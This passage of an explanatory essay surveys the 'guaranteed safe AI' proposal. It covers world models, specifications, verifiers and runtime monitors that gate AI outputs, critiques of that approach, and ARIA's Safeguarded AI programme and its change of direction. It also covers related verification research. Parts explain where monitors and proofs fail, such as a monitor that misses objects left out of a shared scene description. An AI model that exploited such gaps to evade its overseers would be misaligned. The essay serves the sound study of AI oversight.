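- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a specification could only restrict the outputs themselves. Whether the recipe for a new drug is harmful depends on what the drug does in a patient's body, so the proof needs a model of the body too. The verifier has to approve each output before it takes effect, as the controller monitor does for the water tank, so the AI can remain a black box.

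Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Level 1 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Black-box simulator learned from data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect, audited by experts | 5: no model; the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | People judge by intuition | 4: logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
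| Verifier | Improvised tests | 5: automated search for failures that also inspects the AI's internal states | 10: proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Under the proposal, a verifier is strong enough at level 8 or above. At level 8, it can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

The levels don't measure how well a world model fits the world. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at level 4 or 5, citing work by Ivanov and colleagues on self-driving cars as an example. The racing car that Ivanov and colleagues verified had a hand-written sensor model and a level 9 proof, but it crashed because the model left out reflections. At level 5, a specification that holds in every possible world needs no validation, but no braking rule can meet it, because the brakes fail in some possible worlds.

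### Where a world model would come from

Engineers can write a model by hand for a machine in a controlled setting, but hardly for an economy or an ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other sources:

- Language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is computer code that includes random choices. Experts could read and correct it, but its predictions might not be accurate.
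- Software could infer models from data by Bayesian inference. The exact calculation is usually too slow, so neural networks would have to approximate it.
- Researchers could start from the laws of physics and prove that each simplification still allows everything the detailed laws allow. This would take an immense amount of computing.

The proposal includes audits of the model by experts. For learned models, it also includes testing whether the software gives enough probability to models that scientists have already published. Both checks compare the model with expert opinion. The model is compared with reality only through the data used to build it and a monitor that looks for signs of error while the AI operates.

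The model also has to represent what its builders don't know. The paper distinguishes Bayesian uncertainty, which one can express as a probability, from Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can justify a probability. Suppose a plan causes harm with a probability of 0.1 per cent according to one model and 5 per cent according to another. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the first model and gives the second the remaining 10 per cent calculates an overall risk of 0.59 per cent. Someone who can't justify a probability for either model has to assume the worst case, 5 per cent, as in the interval model of the mountain car. If both models are wrong, neither figure is reliable.

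A footnote in the paper shows how the model's error rate affects the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. (Strictly, ε must bound the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors.) For a system that acts once a second, guaranteeing a 99 per cent probability of safety over one hour requires an ε of about 2.8 in a million.

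The paper doesn't explain how to establish ε. With the zero-failure bound from the previous section, engineers would need about 1.1 million steps without a mismatch, or 300 hours of observation, to be 95 per cent confident of that value. The required observation time grows in proportion to the period guaranteed, so a guarantee for one year would require observing one system for 300 years or 300 copies for a year. The conditions during observation would have to match those of later use, but Dalrymple and colleagues write that powerful AI will create new situations and that developers should therefore assume distribution shift.

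### Cells, brains and missing measurements

Critics argue that sufficiently accurate models don't exist for the dangers that matter most. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a whole cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's current state. In 2024, Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in another footnote. A molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone, so they would infer these facts from data and allow for uncertainty.

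Defenders reply that a model can be imprecise as long as it covers everything that might happen. For example, a virus can infect a person only if one of its proteins lets it into a human cell. A computer could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

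The reply answers the claim that a safety proof needs a simulated body. But the check still requires a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable way to predict which pairs interact. It also covers only infection, so DNA that makes a bacterium produce a toxin could pass the check.

Over-approximation works less well for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to consider. If the set includes every possible reaction to a message, the verifier can't prove that any message is harmless. If the set is smaller, someone has to show that real people's behaviour always falls within it.

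The proposal's defenders now largely accept this limit. They recommend the approach for well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains, and consider it a poor fit for chatbots. In a grid, individual choices average out across millions of households, but only while the households act more or less independently. If an AI sends them all the same price signal, millions of cars may start charging at once.

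Restricting the proposal to such domains answers the objection about accuracy, but it gives up much of the original aim, because the argument for urgency was about general AI. Defenders reply that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage any AI could do. That is plausible, but verifying a system such as a power grid doesn't make a general AI system such as a chatbot safe.

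Another reply is to design machines so that proving them safe doesn't require answering the difficult question. A DNA synthesiser, for example, could be built to make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could then prove that its software and locks enforce the list, without modelling the human body. A committee would still have to make the biological judgement about which sequences to approve, but it could do so slowly and correct its decisions later. Of all the replies, this one most reduces what the world model has to contain.

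### Moving the problem into the model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and ask directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

Moving the problem from the AI to the model can still make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a short model of the water tank covers any controller, however complicated, and engineers can test the pipes and valves without understanding the controller. The move is worthwhile when the model is simpler than the AI and someone can test the model separately. This becomes less likely as the AI affects more people and institutions.

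Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Stating the assumptions lets outsiders challenge them, which is an advantage over a safety case that depends on a developer's private judgement, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

The proposal's boldest argument is that an AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that accurate world models are possible. But a safety proof needs a model that is right about everything the AI might do, not just the one course of action it plans to take. People may also be unable to understand the AI's own model.

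As a further layer of protection, the paper proposes a runtime monitor and a trustworthy backup system. It also suggests approving the AI for a limited period, after which the AI has to pass verification again or shut down safely. Shorter periods make the proof easier and leave less time for the world to change in ways the model doesn't capture. The paper describes the whole approach as one part of a portfolio.

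The assumptions behind a proof can fail during operation, so even a system with a guarantee needs monitoring, though some critics find this odd. The harder problem is raising the alarm while a safe action is still available. Nobody can recall a virus after its release, so for that kind of harm the model has to be right beforehand.

### What ARIA planned and what it is building

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. Under the original plan, mathematicians would develop a language for world models, specifications and proofs, and an organisation with an £18 million grant would build the machine-learning side. Application teams would then show that the resulting "gatekeeper", an AI that checks other AIs' outputs against a world model, worked in a safety-critical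 domain.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects. Part of their task is to find ways to build models that over-approximate reality. Nine application teams started in 2025, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One planned to use learning software to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Operators have avoided such software because it comes without safety guarantees. The other team planned to use PRISM, the model checker from the TaxiNet study, to evaluate AI that manages business processes.

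The programme has since changed direction, and ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant shortly before applications closed. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial AI models had improved faster than expected, so the abilities the grant would have paid for seemed likely to arrive anyway.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications for physical systems but let the existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this was because fast progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the programme, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can get the same AI without one.

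In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and the £18 million goes to software that helps large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

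The results for physical systems are modest so far. According to ARIA, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the industry's processes and identified promising uses for AI. This is groundwork for a world model, but on its programme pages ARIA reports no AI that has controlled a physical system under a proved guarantee.

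The cybersecurity work is also at an early stage. ARIA is funding eight projects to test whether AI can make proofs about secure software practical on a large scale. In its open call, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and to have a separate group of testers attack each verified system. This is a better test than a proof alone, because attackers don't have to respect the proof's assumptions.

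### A proof about Signal's encryption

The strongest recent result came from outside the programme. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and their AI agents proved that code implementing the encryption of the messaging app Signal meets its specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that they verified the compiled program, the instructions a processor executes. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The agents flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to review.

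The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the project took four weeks, covered parts of the protocol, and found no new weaknesses. When the researchers applied the method to older versions of Signal, the proof failed because of security flaws that Signal had since fixed.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to reduce the work of writing proofs. This result supports that, since earlier proofs of much smaller programs took years. But software is the easy case for a world model. The proof assumes that the processor, its memory and the operating system behave as described. Manufacturers design processors to follow a written description, but human cells and pedestrians were not designed to follow one. Making proofs easier to write therefore does not answer the objection about validation.

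*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in robotics. AI agents can now write and repair robot programs with little effort, but checking whether a program works requires a simulator or time on a real robot, and the test result may be wrong. In one benchmark, 13 AI systems judged from images whether a robot had completed its task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In another study, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a faulty test, which either required something the instructions had never mentioned or contradicted the instructions.

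### Checks around a model that nobody verifies

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, start from a more modest aim. Foundation models are large general-purpose networks, such as those that interpret camera images or turn instructions into robot movements. Zheng and colleagues don't try to prove them correct. They divide the machine into parts and put checks where the parts meet:

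1. The foundation model turns sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Zheng and colleagues call this a symbolic world model.
2. A contract states what each part assumes and what it should deliver. For example, a perception system might have to report distances to within half a metre in daylight, and "unknown" in fog. The error limits that Waite and colleagues calculated for the mountain car could go into such a contract.
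3. Tests check whether the complete machine meets its requirements. One existing tool uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a restricted language, then checks the translation and builds driving scenarios from it. Another reconstructs scenarios from accident reports.
4. During operation, a monitor and a verified safe controller stand by, as in the Simplex architecture.

Dalrymple and colleagues also leave the AI unverified, but they require a world model that covers all the AI's relevant effects. Zheng and colleagues use proofs only for parts whose correct behaviour can be stated precisely, and test the rest. In their paper, "conformance" means that the machine meets its requirements, whereas in the earlier sections it meant that a model covers the machine. A machine can pass all these tests even if its model is wrong in untested situations.

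Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some alarm thresholds have to come from experiments and are not formal guarantees. One example is how uncertain the perception system may become before the safe controller takes over. The safety of the machine as a whole is therefore supported by a mixture of proofs and measurements, and they list how to combine the two as an open research problem.

The description of the scene is the weakest point. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian out of the description, a monitor that uses the same description will miss them too. Zheng and colleagues want each part to pass on its uncertainty, but an object missing from the description has no uncertainty attached to it. Giving the monitor a separate sensor would help.

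The paper is a research agenda. Several of the tools exist, but the paper reports no experiment with the complete arrangement. Its advantage over the 2024 proposal is that engineers could introduce the parts one at a time, and each would be useful even if the others never worked.

### World models that an agent learns and a verifier checks

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an AI agent should learn its own world model in a form that a verifier can analyse. The learned model simplifies the environment, so the agent also has to estimate how far off the model's predictions are.

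Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. It has learned mostly in the main corridor when it finds a shortcut with a high predicted reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has hardly been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. An agent that searches for the best plan tends to choose routes like this, where the model's predictions are too optimistic. The verifier should therefore treat the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

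Researchers can already learn world models and measure their error, but Delgrange writes that current error estimates are conservative and often require that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has explored everywhere. The first condition fails as soon as the robot changes its route. Delgrange plans to update the estimates as the robot moves but has not yet done so.

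A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one in all of them. This deals with the shortcut directly, because some of those models will contain forklifts. It works for small problems with plenty of data. Recent theory extends the guarantee to deep learning, but no practical algorithm yet also uses the world model to choose actions.

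Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a new world model when the robot meets an unfamiliar situation. If a corridor is blocked, the language model would describe the changed warehouse as a PRISM program, and a model checker would look for violations of the specification. The language model would then correct the program, and the robot would try out the resulting plan and collect more data. The model checker can find collisions that the program allows, but it would miss a collision with a forklift that the program leaves out. To detect the forklift, the robot needs observations from the new route, which it has to collect without a guarantee.
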